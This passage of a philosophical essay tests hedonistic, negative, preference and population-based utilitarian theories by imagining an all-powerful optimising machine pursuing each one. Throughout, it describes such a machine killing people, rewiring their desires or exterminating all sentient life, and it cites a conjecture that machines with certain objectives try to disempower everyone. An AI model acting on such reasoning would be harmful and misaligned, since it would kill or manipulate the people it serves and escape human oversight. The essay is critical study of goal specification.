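These savings are safe only if the machine's definition of pleasure is correct. Bostrom's machine takes any shortcut that leaves the pleasure intact according to that definition. If the definition wrongly treats looking up a stored answer as equivalent to feeling something, the machine will use lookup tables everywhere, and all feeling may disappear from the universe while the score keeps rising. A small mistake in the definition could therefore turn hedonium into another universe of counters, and an observer might not be able to tell the two apart.

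If the pleasure is real, there could be an enormous amount of it. Bostrom estimated how much computing a civilisation that colonised space could eventually do with the matter and energy within its reach. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to his book, gives his estimate as at least about 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives, each lived by a computer simulation of a human brain. Bostrom writes that if one teardrop stood for all the happiness in one such life, the tears could fill the earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and that people had better make sure these "truly are tears of joy."

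The estimate assumes that someone colonises the reachable universe and devotes it to computing. It also assumes that each life takes about 10^27 operations, as the two figures together imply. For a life of a century, or about 3 × 10^9 seconds, that is roughly 3 × 10^17 operations per second. If each life took a million times more computation, there would still be 10^52 lives, and the argument would be the same. The assumption that an emulated brain has experiences matters much more, because without experiences there would be no happy lives.

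Bostrom was counting whole human lives, but hedonium's stripped-down circuitry would need less computing to produce the same bliss. If it needed a thousandth as much, the same resources would yield 10^61 lifetimes of bliss. As in the universe of 100 units, people produce less pleasure than hedonium would with the same resources, so the machine kills them. The machine understands pleasure correctly, and the theory ranks this universe above every other. A better definition of pleasure would have prevented the counters, but it would not stop the machine from killing people to make hedonium.

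### How to count pleasure

Shulman asked whether a joule of energy could produce as much pain as pleasure, and by default he expected that it could. A hedonistic machine would be built to make only pleasure, so the answer matters mainly if the machine has a programming error. If a programmer put a minus sign in the wrong place, the machine would build dolorium, matter arranged to produce pain. If Shulman was right, the result would contain as much pain as the intended universe would have contained pleasure.

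Knutsson (2017) objected that it is unclear what a unit of pleasure is. He compared Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One leading proposal is that the unit is a just noticeable difference, the smallest change the subject can detect. An experimenter could perhaps ask people to report such changes, but it is much less clear what would count as one in a fish or purpose-built hardware. A machine that maximised just noticeable differences might build minds that register a vast number of tiny steps without seeming any happier than an ordinary contented person. Knutsson thinks some people would feel the machine had cheated.

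Measuring how long a pleasure lasts raises a similar problem. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the duration of a pleasant experience means clock time or time as the subject feels it. A computer can run the same mind at different speeds. If felt time counts, a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain can experience a thousand seconds of bliss in each second of clock time. If clock time counts, running a mind faster adds no value, and the machine would run its minds as slowly as it could to save energy.

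### Whether identical copies add anything

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie fills the universe with identical minds. This would be pointless if a second copy of an experience added nothing to the first. In *Quantity of Experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same physical state. Duplication is the view that the brains produce two experiences, and unification is the view that they produce only one.

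Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would be harmless, because the copy would add no pain. Torturing someone would also add no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, which he thought likely on the evidence of the time, chance alone would produce every possible brain state somewhere, so nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

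He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the afterglow of the Big Bang, at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will have faulty instruments that read 3.1. People can still trust a reading of 2.7, because if that is the true temperature, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But under Unification, each possible experience occurs exactly once. Misleading observations would be as common as accurate ones, so people could learn little about the world from observation.

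Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping matter between them piece by piece until the brains have changed places. If you are one of these brains, you end up on the other side without moving across the table at any moment. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the story fits Duplication just as well, with one experience at each end of the table throughout.

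If Zuboff were right, identical copies of a blissful experience would add no value, so the machine would make as many different ones as it could. That would not help people much, because the easiest way to make two experiences differ is to change a trivial detail, such as a shade of blue. The machine would fill the universe with nearly identical blissful experiences.

If Bostrom is right, the machine needs a rule for what counts as a separate copy of a mind. He imagines a computer with copper wires that runs a conscious mind. If someone splits every wire and other component lengthways with insulation, two computers now run the same mind and there are two experiences, even before the halves are moved apart. A machine that counts experiences would therefore make its wires as thin as possible. Doubling each component separately and rejoining the paths after each one adds no experience, because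 no part of the second circuit is large enough to support one by itself. By the same reasoning, minds that share most of their machinery might amount to fewer experiences than the machine's designers expected. Bostrom also argues that a system with unreliable parts can contain a fractional number of experiences. The machine's objective would then have to specify the value of, for example, six-tenths of an intensely pleasurable experience.

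### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie gives every tiny mind the most pleasurable experience possible. This may not maximise total pleasure. Knutsson points out that under standard utilitarianism only the sum of pleasure matters, not how intense any of it is. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, argues that the sum could be higher with mediocre experiences, on the premise that each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the one before.

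Suppose, for example, that the machine has 100 units of resources, and that it uses 1 unit to reach a planet and another *w*² units to raise the planet's pleasure to level *w*. At level 3, each planet takes 10 units, so the machine can reach ten planets and produce a total of 30. At level 1, each planet takes 2 units, so it can reach fifty planets and produce a total of 50. No other level gives a higher total, so the machine makes fifty planets mildly content.

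Trammell adds that the best level is generally higher when the machine has limited time, because expansion through space brings diminishing returns. If it has time to reach only ten planets, its best plan is to spend 10 units on each and raise them all to level 3. Level 3 is also the best choice, even with unlimited planets, if reaching a planet costs 9 units instead of 1. Nobody knows the real cost curve for bliss, so a hedonistic universe might be ecstatic or merely comfortable. Trammell's title seems to allude to Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, which describes an enormous population whose painless, drab lives contain little besides "muzak and potatoes".

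The machine may not copy the smallest mind. Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that two experiences can be equally intense while one is bigger, much as one visual field can be wider than another, and that the bigger one then contains more welfare. If so, the machine has to compare minds of every size. The one that produces welfare most efficiently might be large, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be human.

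### Super-beneficiaries

Digital minds need not be simple to be better than people at producing happiness. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", individuals who convert resources into well-being more efficiently than any human. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined such a creature and called it a utility monster.

A universe of super-beneficiaries might be easier to like than one of hedonium, because they could have friends and projects, and some people might willingly make room for them. But a machine that maximises pleasure would value those friendships only for the pleasure they produce. If deleting a super-beneficiary's memories would free resources for more pleasure elsewhere, the machine would delete them. It would continue until only hedonium was left, unless rich lives happened to produce the most pleasure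 from the same resources.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on the paper, argues that the paper conflates two possibilities. A single digital mind might get more out of a resource than any human could, or many digital minds might do so only collectively. One of the paper's reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds can multiply quickly, but this affects only how many there will be, not how much each one benefits. A machine that adds up pleasure can ignore the difference, but people judging the outcome may not want to. In the universe of 100 units, each tiny mind felt a fifth as much pleasure as a human, so the tiny minds won only because of their numbers. Giving way to them is harder to accept than giving way to one being with far more at stake than anyone else.

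### The experience machine

Muehlhauser and Helm compare people with glossed brains to people in Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Someone inside could experience writing a great novel and would believe they had really written it. Nozick thought people have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it.

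Hedonists can reply that people refuse for other reasons. They may distrust the technology or be attached to the life they know. Suppose you learned that your whole life so far had taken place inside the machine, and you could now leave for an unfamiliar life outside. You might well hesitate, and if so, attachment to the familiar may also explain some of the reluctance to go in.

The experience machine is an imperfect guide to the genie because it concerns what would be good for the person who plugs in. *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi, 2021) uses the term "prudential hedonism" for the claim that pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good for the person living it. Someone could accept this claim and still reject a universe of hedonium, because the people who die to make room for the pleasure would not feel it.

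Hedonium also takes away more than Nozick's machine does. A person in Nozick's tank still experiences having friends, facing setbacks and writing a novel, but Bostrom's machine would eliminate these experiences as waste. Someone who would happily plug into Nozick's machine might still object to a universe of hedonium because nobody in it would have even the illusion of a life.

### Accepting the outcome

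A hedonist can also approve of the universe of hedonium. The argument starts from the claim that pleasure is good in itself. Rawlette defends this claim in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* by arguing for a conceptual connection between pleasure and goodness. If pleasure is good wherever it occurs, and twice as much is twice as good, then the universe with the most pleasure is the best one.

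Hedonists still have to explain why almost everyone recoils from hedonium. Perhaps people imagine being bored by one experience repeating forever, but a mind in hedonium would feel nothing unpleasant, including boredom. People also learn to value variety because it makes ordinary lives happier, and they may still value it where it would add no happiness.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce offers a different explanation. He thinks the prospect doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose their sense of self, so the bliss wouldn't seem to be theirs. Yet people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lost their sense of identity during it. He asks whether anyone would want something far better to stop if it were available indefinitely.

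Pearce writes that for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians should work for "gradients of bliss", in which minds move between good states and better ones, rather than start making hedonium. He believes intelligence depends on responding to such differences, which uniform bliss would rule out. But he also thinks classical utilitarians are committed to hedonium in the long run. They must value future pleasure as much as present pleasure, so if hedonium is feasible, they seem to have a duty to work towards it, even if it is millennia away. Pearce remarks that utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators, who could not turn galaxies into hedonium.

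Explaining people's reluctance does not show that it is a mistake. A love of variety may have begun as a means to pleasure, but people can come to value something for its own sake, whatever first led them to value it. The defence can also rely on a definition of "pleasure" that makes its claim trivially true. If the word means whatever makes one moment preferable to another, then of course people prefer moments with more pleasure. But many people prefer an hour with a real friend to an identical-seeming hour with an imaginary one. Under this definition, the friend's reality is part of the pleasure, and hedonium cannot supply a real friend.

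None of this will move a hedonist who uses the word in its ordinary sense, has pictured hedonium accurately and still wants it.

### Pleasure as a proxy for happy lives

Critics of hedonium can explain why pleasure might seem to be all that matters even if it is not. At present, every creature that feels pleasure has a life. People and animals last through time, remember things and want things, so the only way to add pleasure is to make some creature's life go better or to create a new creature. Pleasure is therefore a good proxy for the happy lives people care about, but it stops being one once a machine can produce pleasure without lives. A utilitarian who looks forward to 10^58 happy lives may be picturing people who fall in love and learn the cello, but the theory does not require such people to exist.

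Friendship might disappear, for example. A simulated person with friends needs some representation of each of them in her mind. If a hundred people all know one another, the computer has to maintain 9,900 of these representations, whereas a hundred hermits need none. If hermits can be just as happy, a machine that maximises pleasure would simulate hermits instead, because it could run more of them with the same computing power.

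A hedonist may reply that pleasure cannot exist without lives. Perhaps pleasure requires consciousness, and consciousness requires memory, desires and a sense of oneself as lasting through time. Bostrom's machine would then have to keep much more of each mind, because cutting these parts would destroy the pleasure. This might be true, and it would make the machine's universe far less bleak. But anyone who is relieved to hear it values lives as well as pleasure, because they would have rejected the universe with the most pleasure if consciousness had not required these things.

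The hedonist could instead amend the theory so that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life. This excludes both the counters and the endless loops, but it may also exclude the pleasures of a fish or a newborn baby, which have no plans and no life story. It is also hard to explain why pleasure should count only within a life unless lives contain other good things, in which case hedonism is false. The machine would look for whatever met the new definition of a life using the fewest resources, which might be a very short life, spent alone, with false memories of a happy childhood.

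## Testing negative, preference and population-based theories

A hedonistic machine kills people because it could use their resources to produce more pleasure elsewhere. Someone might try to prevent this by choosing negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering. A machine with this goal would have no reason to build hedonium, but also none to keep people alive.

### The benevolent world-exploder

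Karl Popper proposed the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). According to Tabatabaei's *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (2026), Popper was reacting against utopian politics, which could excuse tyranny by promising happiness. He wanted governments to aim for the least avoidable suffering for all.

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought people would rightly call using it wicked.

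He applied the same reasoning to ordinary murder. On this theory, a painless death benefits the victim by sparing them all later suffering. Friends might grieve, but the theory implies that they should be glad for the victim, and the state could prevent general panic by licensing the killings. The death need not be painless, since a lifetime of toothache and illness usually outweighs "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, extends this to the whole world, arguing that a consistent negative utilitarian would destroy it even by violent means, because everyday life contains far more suffering than the destruction would.

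Muehlhauser and Helm make the argument with a machine that minimises human suffering. If there are no humans, there is no human suffering, so the machine finds a way to kill everyone painlessly. By its measure, an empty world, with zero suffering, is better than a world of ten billion delighted people in which one person has a headache.

The machine could also rebuild people's brains so that they never suffer. But a living person might still suffer if something went wrong, and the objective doesn't count anything good in that person's life. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a headache would therefore be a reason to prefer the empty world.

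### Replies to Smart

Some of the replies that Tabatabaei discusses are practical. David Pearce argues that nobody could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life without causing great distress. The philosopher Clark Wolf similarly argues that killing the people who suffer most would frighten everyone else. These are good reasons for a human not to try, but they don't apply to a machine with superpower, which could act before anyone knew of the danger.

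Harry Acton and John Watkins, two followers of Popper, replied that R. N. Smart had confused reducing suffering with eliminating it. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, said this was like denying that zero is a number. He is plainly right about a machine that minimises a quantity. Popper's restriction to *avoidable* suffering doesn't change this, because a machine that can end all life can avoid all suffering.

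Acton and Watkins have a better case as interpreters of Popper, who put two other principles, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", alongside reducing suffering. Smart anticipated this point and justified the ban on tyranny on the grounds that even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run. That justification doesn't rule out using the weapon, which would leave no one to be miserable later. If reducing suffering takes priority, the other two principles won't save anyone, and if it doesn't, the theory is no longer purely negative utilitarian. Tabatabaei recommends adding a right to life, which would make the theory combine a total of suffering with a rule.

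Watkins also pointed out that sentient life might evolve again after the destruction. Knutsson adds that if only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer, with nobody left to help them. Humans might also have reduced suffering elsewhere in the universe. A negative utilitarian with one bomb should take these possibilities seriously. The genie would respond to them by killing the animals too, then travelling from star to star to make sure nothing capable of suffering ever appeared. It might cover as much of space as a hedonistic machine would, but it would leave no sentient life there.

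In *Exit duty generator*, Häyry tries to avoid a duty to end all sentient life by revising what the theory counts. His version aims to reduce the frustration of two needs: not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When helping some would frustrate the needs of others, he defers the case for a fuller ethical analysis. That seems sensible for a person, but the genie must be given principles that cover every situation in advance, so someone would have to finish all those analyses before it returned.

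### Killing everyone and replacing them

Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism did better here, because it counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson replies that it faces a similar problem. He quotes Dale Jamieson, who noted in 1984 that a utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. Knutsson also imagines a paradise with no suffering. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill all its inhabitants and replace them with beings who had slightly more well-being in total.

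Knutsson gives two replies to a possible defence of ordinary utilitarianism, that it permits killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. The first is that nobody has explained how to count the situations, and the second is that in some of them only ordinary utilitarianism permits the killing. Suppose the present population has 50 units of pleasure and 20 of suffering, and its replacements would have 1,000 of pleasure and 200 of suffering. Replacement is better under ordinary utilitarianism because the balance rises from 30 to 800, but worse under negative utilitarianism because suffering rises tenfold.

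This is little comfort if the genie chooses what to do, because it can also kill everyone without replacing them. That would reduce suffering to zero, so a negative utilitarian genie would reject the replacement and still kill everyone.

Knutsson thinks the killings that ordinary utilitarianism recommends are more objectionable. People generally find it easier to accept killing that prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. They are less willing to accept killing somebody to make room for a happier person. An ordinary utilitarian can reply that failing to create an enormous amount of happiness is also a great evil. Whether that is true depends on how happiness compares with suffering, which is the original disagreement between the two theories.

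Another defence is that a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out mass murder, rather than calculate the consequences of each act. Knutsson points out that this leaves the standard of right action unchanged, so killing everyone could still be right even if someone with that character would never do it. The defence is even weaker for a machine built to calculate consequences.

He concludes that people should not replace negative utilitarianism with ordinary utilitarianism just because the negative theory would destroy the world. He does not claim to have shown that extinction is acceptable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* reports that even Johan Gustafsson, a critic of the negative theory, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against the classical one. Gustafsson offers new counterexamples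 that he believes have no such counterparts, but the reply disputes this.

### If every life has a negative balance

Ordinary hedonism might lead a machine to exterminate all sentient life rather than replace it. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) imagines a machine that adopts hedonistic utilitarianism and then discovers that every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. Every inhabited world then has a balance below zero, so the machine prefers a world without sentient creatures, where the balance is zero.

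Häggström acknowledges that many people, himself included, say they are mostly happy. He asks whether such reports are reliable, since evolution might have given people badly mistaken views about their own happiness. Other animals cannot report how they feel, and the experts who estimate their welfare disagree. Knutsson cites two specialists, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and Shields gave them −8.

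For the genie, though, extinction is the best outcome only if every *possible* mind would have a negative balance, as Häggström's case assumes. If the genie could build even one kind of mind with a positive balance, it would score above zero by replacing everyone with copies of that mind. The assumption is therefore much stronger than the claim that existing creatures, such as chickens, have bad lives.

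Knutsson has a reason for accepting something close to it. He believes that positive well-being does not exist, and that what people call a pleasant experience is one with fewer problems than usual. In his own moments of great success, he has felt mainly relief. Introspection has not settled whether he is right, but if he is, there is never any pleasure to count, and a machine that maximises pleasure minus suffering does exactly what a machine that minimises suffering does. A programmer who chose the ordinary theory to avoid extinction would then get extinction anyway.

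### Changing desires instead of satisfying them

People might fare better if the machine tried to give them what they want instead of making them feel good. Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies people's preferences overall. A preference is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not they find out. Someone who wants to write a real novel would therefore not get what they want from Nozick's experience machine, which would only give them the experience of writing one.

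There are two ways to make someone's preferences match the world. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, gives the example of Ann, who wants an apple and has a banana. We could give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. The theory as stated counts both as equally good, so a machine will use whichever is easier.

Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground. They give two reasons why this would score higher than a utopia built around people's current desires.

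Their first reason is that people's preferences are incoherent. Suppose a man prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. Wherever the machine puts him, he would rather be somewhere else. The machine can't fix this by rearranging houses and railways, but it can by changing one of his three preferences.

Their second reason is that people's preferences conflict. If two chess players both want to be world champion, satisfying one disappoints the other, however rich the world becomes. The machine can satisfy both completely if neither cares about chess any more.

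Even coherent and compatible desires would be at risk, because rewiring people may use fewer resources than giving them what they already want. Suppose it takes 1 unit of resources to give a person everything she wants now, but only 0.05 units to rewire her and look after her. With 100 units, the machine can fully satisfy either 100 people as they are or 2,000 rewired ones.

Some preferences are even easier to satisfy than wanting to lie on the ground. Zinke describes a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and creates very strong preferences for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person passionately wants it to be even. The genie could satisfy these preferences without changing anything outside people's minds. It could then build vast numbers of new minds that wanted only what was already true. Human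 beings need food, so the matter used to sustain them would satisfy more preferences if it were used for new minds instead.

### Attempts to protect existing desires

An obvious fix is to count only the desires that people have before the machine acts. Almost nobody now wants to lie on the ground for ever, so the machine would gain nothing by rewiring people to want it. Hibbard proposed his utility function for the same purpose.

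Under a strict version of the repair, if a six-year-old girl wants to live in a tree and never go to school when the genie returns, the machine will still be honouring those wishes when she is forty. The desires of people born later will not count unless somebody alive today cares about those people.

Zinke considers a more flexible rule of satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only where satisfying them is impossible. She argues that changing a preference is sometimes right. If Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, her parents are right to interest her in painting. If Ann and Ben can afford only one honeymoon and want to go to different places, it would help if one of them came to prefer the other's choice.

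However, the exception for impossible cases brings back most of the problem. Nearly everyone has some incoherent or conflicting preferences, which are impossible to satisfy, and these are the ones Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to rewrite. The parents and honeymooners in Zinke's examples use gentle methods and stop when the problem is solved, but the rule does not require a machine to do either.

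She also doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify a rule that gives priority to existing desires. If satisfaction is all that matters, a new desire should be as good as an old one. The natural justification is that people should shape their own desires, which is a value other than satisfaction. The genie would follow the rule without a justification, but anyone who feels the rule is needed does not quite believe in preference utilitarianism.

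Another repair appeals to people's desires about their own desires. Most people would strongly object to having their wishes rewritten, so perhaps the machine would frustrate more desires than it satisfied. Zinke replies that the machine would only have to change desires in the right order. Suppose Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to tamper with that ambition. The machine first removes her wish not to be tampered with, and then removes the ambition. If she has an endless series of such wishes, each protecting the one below, the machine changes them all at once. If she has a single wish that nobody interfere with that very wish, the machine cannot remove it without violating it, but this would be one violation weighed against all the desires satisfied afterwards.

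Combining the two repairs gives more protection. If the machine keeps counting Ann's original wish after deleting it, the deletion always counts as a loss, and new desires add nothing to offset it. But some desires about desires favour changing people. Muehlhauser and Helm mention Mary, who wants cake and wishes she didn't. A machine could rewire Mary with her approval, but it would need some way to decide how far that approval extended.

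The programmer could also forbid the machine to interfere with people's desires, but would then have to define interference. If the ban covers only direct changes to the brain, the machine can arrange children's schooling, food and company so that they grow up wanting very little. If it covers every influence on what people want, the machine can hardly do anything, because even opening a swimming pool makes some people want to swim. A ban on changing desires also doesn't prevent the machine from creating new minds that are easier to please. Muehlhauser and Helm propose counting better-informed desires instead.

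### A formal definition of preference

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering takes a more hopeful view. It notes that objections to moral machines tend to take the form "the machine would do X, and nobody wants that." Preference utilitarianism seems to answer them all, because a machine that satisfies preferences won't do X if nobody wants it. If people want to govern themselves, the machine will let them, unless other preferences weigh more.

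Building such a machine requires defining preferences without already knowing which parts of the world have them. Oesterheld, the essay's author, attempted this in a separate paper, *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015). The paper represents the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each take one of a few states and change from moment to moment by a fixed rule. This world contains only structures, which are patterns of states in finite groups of cells, and none of them is labelled as a person.

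For any structure *s* and any utility function *u*, Oesterheld asks how likely it is that *u* was the goal of whoever chose *s*. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. P(*u*) is how plausible the goal is in itself, and simpler goals are more plausible. P(*s*) is the probability of the structure whatever the goal.

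For example, the formula gives a fairly high probability that a thermostat's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, because someone who wanted that might well choose a thermostat, few other objects would do the job, and the goal is simple. The thermostat also increases entropy, or disorder, but almost anything else in its place would too, so this is poor evidence that increasing entropy is its goal. A stone is not much use for any purpose, so its most probable utility function is constant, which means it gives every outcome the same value and makes no difference to any decision.

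A structure's welfare is the sum of the values that all possible utility functions give to the whole history of the world, each weighted by the probability that the structure has that function. The machine's objective is the total welfare of all structures that ever exist.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the functions *u* and 2*u* describe the same preferences but the second counts twice as much in the sum, a problem he sets aside. He also acknowledges that the sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. He calls the work a first step and "not immediately applicable".

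It also seems to fail the optimiser test in a familiar way. The sum includes every structure that ever exists, and the machine can decide which ones exist. The essay holds that preferences come in degrees, with humans above mice and mice above bacteria, so a thermostat presumably counts for very little. But the machine could make a great many thermostats, each in a room at its preferred 20 degrees. Living people would object, and their objections would count, but enough thermostats could outweigh them. The reply that the machine won't do what nobody wants therefore works only if the machine can't create new things that have preferences.

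### Totals and averages

Theories based on pleasure, suffering or satisfied desires all lead the machine to replace existing individuals, because it controls how many individuals exist and of what kind. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The two simplest methods are to add up everyone's welfare and to average it.

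Suppose one world contains a million people with a welfare of 100 each, and another contains 200 million people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living. Total welfare is 100 million in the first world and 200 million in the second, so the second is better on a total view. This is an instance of what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

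Under the total view, the machine would produce whichever lives yield the most welfare per unit of resources. These would not necessarily be drab lives, since people's quality of life would depend on a fact about engineering. If a life at welfare level 100 takes fifty times the resources of a life at level 1, the excellent lives yield twice as much welfare per unit of resources, and the machine would produce those. If it takes 150 times the resources, the machine would produce the drab lives instead.

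Averaging welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a mean of 100 is better than a mean of 1 however many people there are. But if four people have welfare of 10, 8, 6 and 4, their mean is 7, and the machine can raise it to 9 by painlessly killing the two who are worst off. It can then raise the mean to 10 by killing the person at 8. Only the person at 10 is left, and the machine has no reason to kill them.

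This happens because the dead drop out of the calculation. Suppose the machine instead averages over everyone who has ever lived, and the four figures are each person's total welfare over a full life. If it kills the lower two halfway through, when they have had 3 and 2, those scores stay in the average, which falls from 7 to (10 + 8 + 3 + 2)/4, or 5.75. Under this version, killing someone whose remaining years would have been good lowers the average.

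The change protects the four only if nobody can replace them. Suppose the resources that the two victims would have used can support ten new people at 10 each. The total is then 123 across fourteen lives, and the mean is about 8.8, so the machine still kills the two. It would also prevent the birth of anyone whose life would be worse than the historical average, even if that life would be very happy. To calculate that average, it would need to know how good past lives were, including those of the ancient Egyptians.

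Both versions of the average view can also favor adding people in torment over adding very happy people. If a million people are at 100, adding another million very happy people at 90 lowers the mean to 95. Adding a thousand people in torment at −100 lowers it only to 99.8, so a machine that had to choose would add the thousand in torment.

### What Arrhenius proved

Gustaf Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, proved several theorems showing that no formula can avoid all these results. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) restates two of them for AI developers. The simpler one shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy four conditions that nearly everyone finds reasonable.

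- *Quality.* There is some population of equally and extremely happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone in a population better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take a few people who are very well off and enough others who are badly off. It would be at least as good if everyone had the same welfare, at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
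- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one in which everybody is happier is better.

Suppose the happy population in the quality condition is a million people at welfare 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding 200 million people at 1 is no worse, by dominance addition. Giving all 201 million people a welfare of 2 is then no worse either, by inequality aversion, provided that 200 million is enough for that condition to apply. If it isn't, we can add more people. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better, by egalitarian dominance, so 201 million people at 3 are better than the original million at 100. But a life at 3 is still barely worth living, so the quality condition implies that the original million are at least as good, which is a contradiction.

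Every complete and consistent ranking must break one of the four conditions. The total view breaks the quality condition. The average view breaks dominance addition, because the 200 million added people lower the average. Arrhenius's other theorem similarly establishes that every ranking has at least one of six unwelcome results, including the Repugnant Conclusion.

The theorems do not show that a machine would cause a catastrophe, since the populations a ranking gets wrong might never arise. An optimiser is more likely than a government to produce one of them, because it chooses which populations arise.

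### Why Eckersley wanted uncertain objectives

Eckersley considers several ways around the theorems before recommending that machines with power over people's lives should not have utility functions in the strict sense. One is to mix the theories. Suppose a programmer adds total and average welfare, and gives the average enough weight that the two count equally in a world of eight billion people with a mean welfare of 7. Each then contributes 56 billion to the score. If technology later allows eight trillion people at a welfare of 1, the average contributes only 8 billion, but the total contributes 8 trillion. The machine chooses the crowded world because the total now adds a thousand times as much to the score as the average does.

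Another response is to accept one of the unwelcome results, as some philosophers do when they defend the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley objects that experts and the public disagree about which result to accept, so it would be irresponsible to build one person's answer into a powerful machine. Training a machine on human choices does not help if it still produces a complete ranking, because the theorems apply to that ranking too.

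He concludes that the machine should be uncertain. One method is to let it treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. It has to do this for at least two of the comparisons in a contradiction like the one above, because if it left open only how the million happy people compare with the 201 million at 3, the other comparisons would still imply an answer.

The other method is to give each comparison a probability. The four conditions cannot all be true, so the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a contradiction with *n* steps, at least one must be 1/*n* or more. A machine that assigned lower probabilities to all of them would be inconsistent.

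Eckersley suggests that an uncertain machine could take the action most likely to be best if it beats the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask a human supervisor. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower everyone else. He conjectures that machines with uncertain objectives will not, unless others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

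The second conjecture depends heavily on how the machine uses its uncertainty. Suppose it gives the total view a probability of 60% and the average view 40%, multiplies each score by its probability, and maximises the sum. It is still uncertain about morality, but it again has a single utility function, which it will pursue as relentlessly as before. Most of the safety in Eckersley's proposal seems to come from the rule that the machine should stop and ask, but the genie allows no further consultation after the fifty years are up.

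### Priority for the worse off, and perfection

A programmer could express prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, by taking the square root of each individual's welfare before adding. In the universe of 100 units, this made the machine favor tiny minds even more. It also makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Under plain addition, 200 million people with drab lives at welfare 1 score twice as high as a million people at 100, but with square roots they score twenty times as high (200 million against 10 million). Knutsson expects prioritarians to find it about as hard as other utilitarians do to explain why the machine should not kill everyone and replace them.

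Perfectionism, which values developed human capacities such as reasoning, gives some protection against the worst results so far, because neither a mind in an endless loop of bliss nor a person lying on the ground develops these capacities. But a machine that added up development would still look for the highly developed mind that needed the fewest resources, and would fill the universe with copies of it. If the programmer made only the greatest achievements count, the machine might devote everything to one great mathematician, and whether she liked mathematics would matter only if liking it helped her work.

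## Testing rights, rules and duties

The machines in the previous tests killed people because the deaths improved a total or an average. A theory of rights seems to rule this out, since it forbids such killings regardless of their effect on the total or average. How well it protects people depends on how a programmer turns the right to life into an instruction.

### The fewest killings or no killing

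Nozick distinguished two ways of taking rights seriously. A person could try to minimise the total number of rights violations in the world, or they could treat rights as side constraints, which are limits on their own actions. If an official could calm a murderous mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent, doing so might minimise violations, but a side constraint would forbid it.

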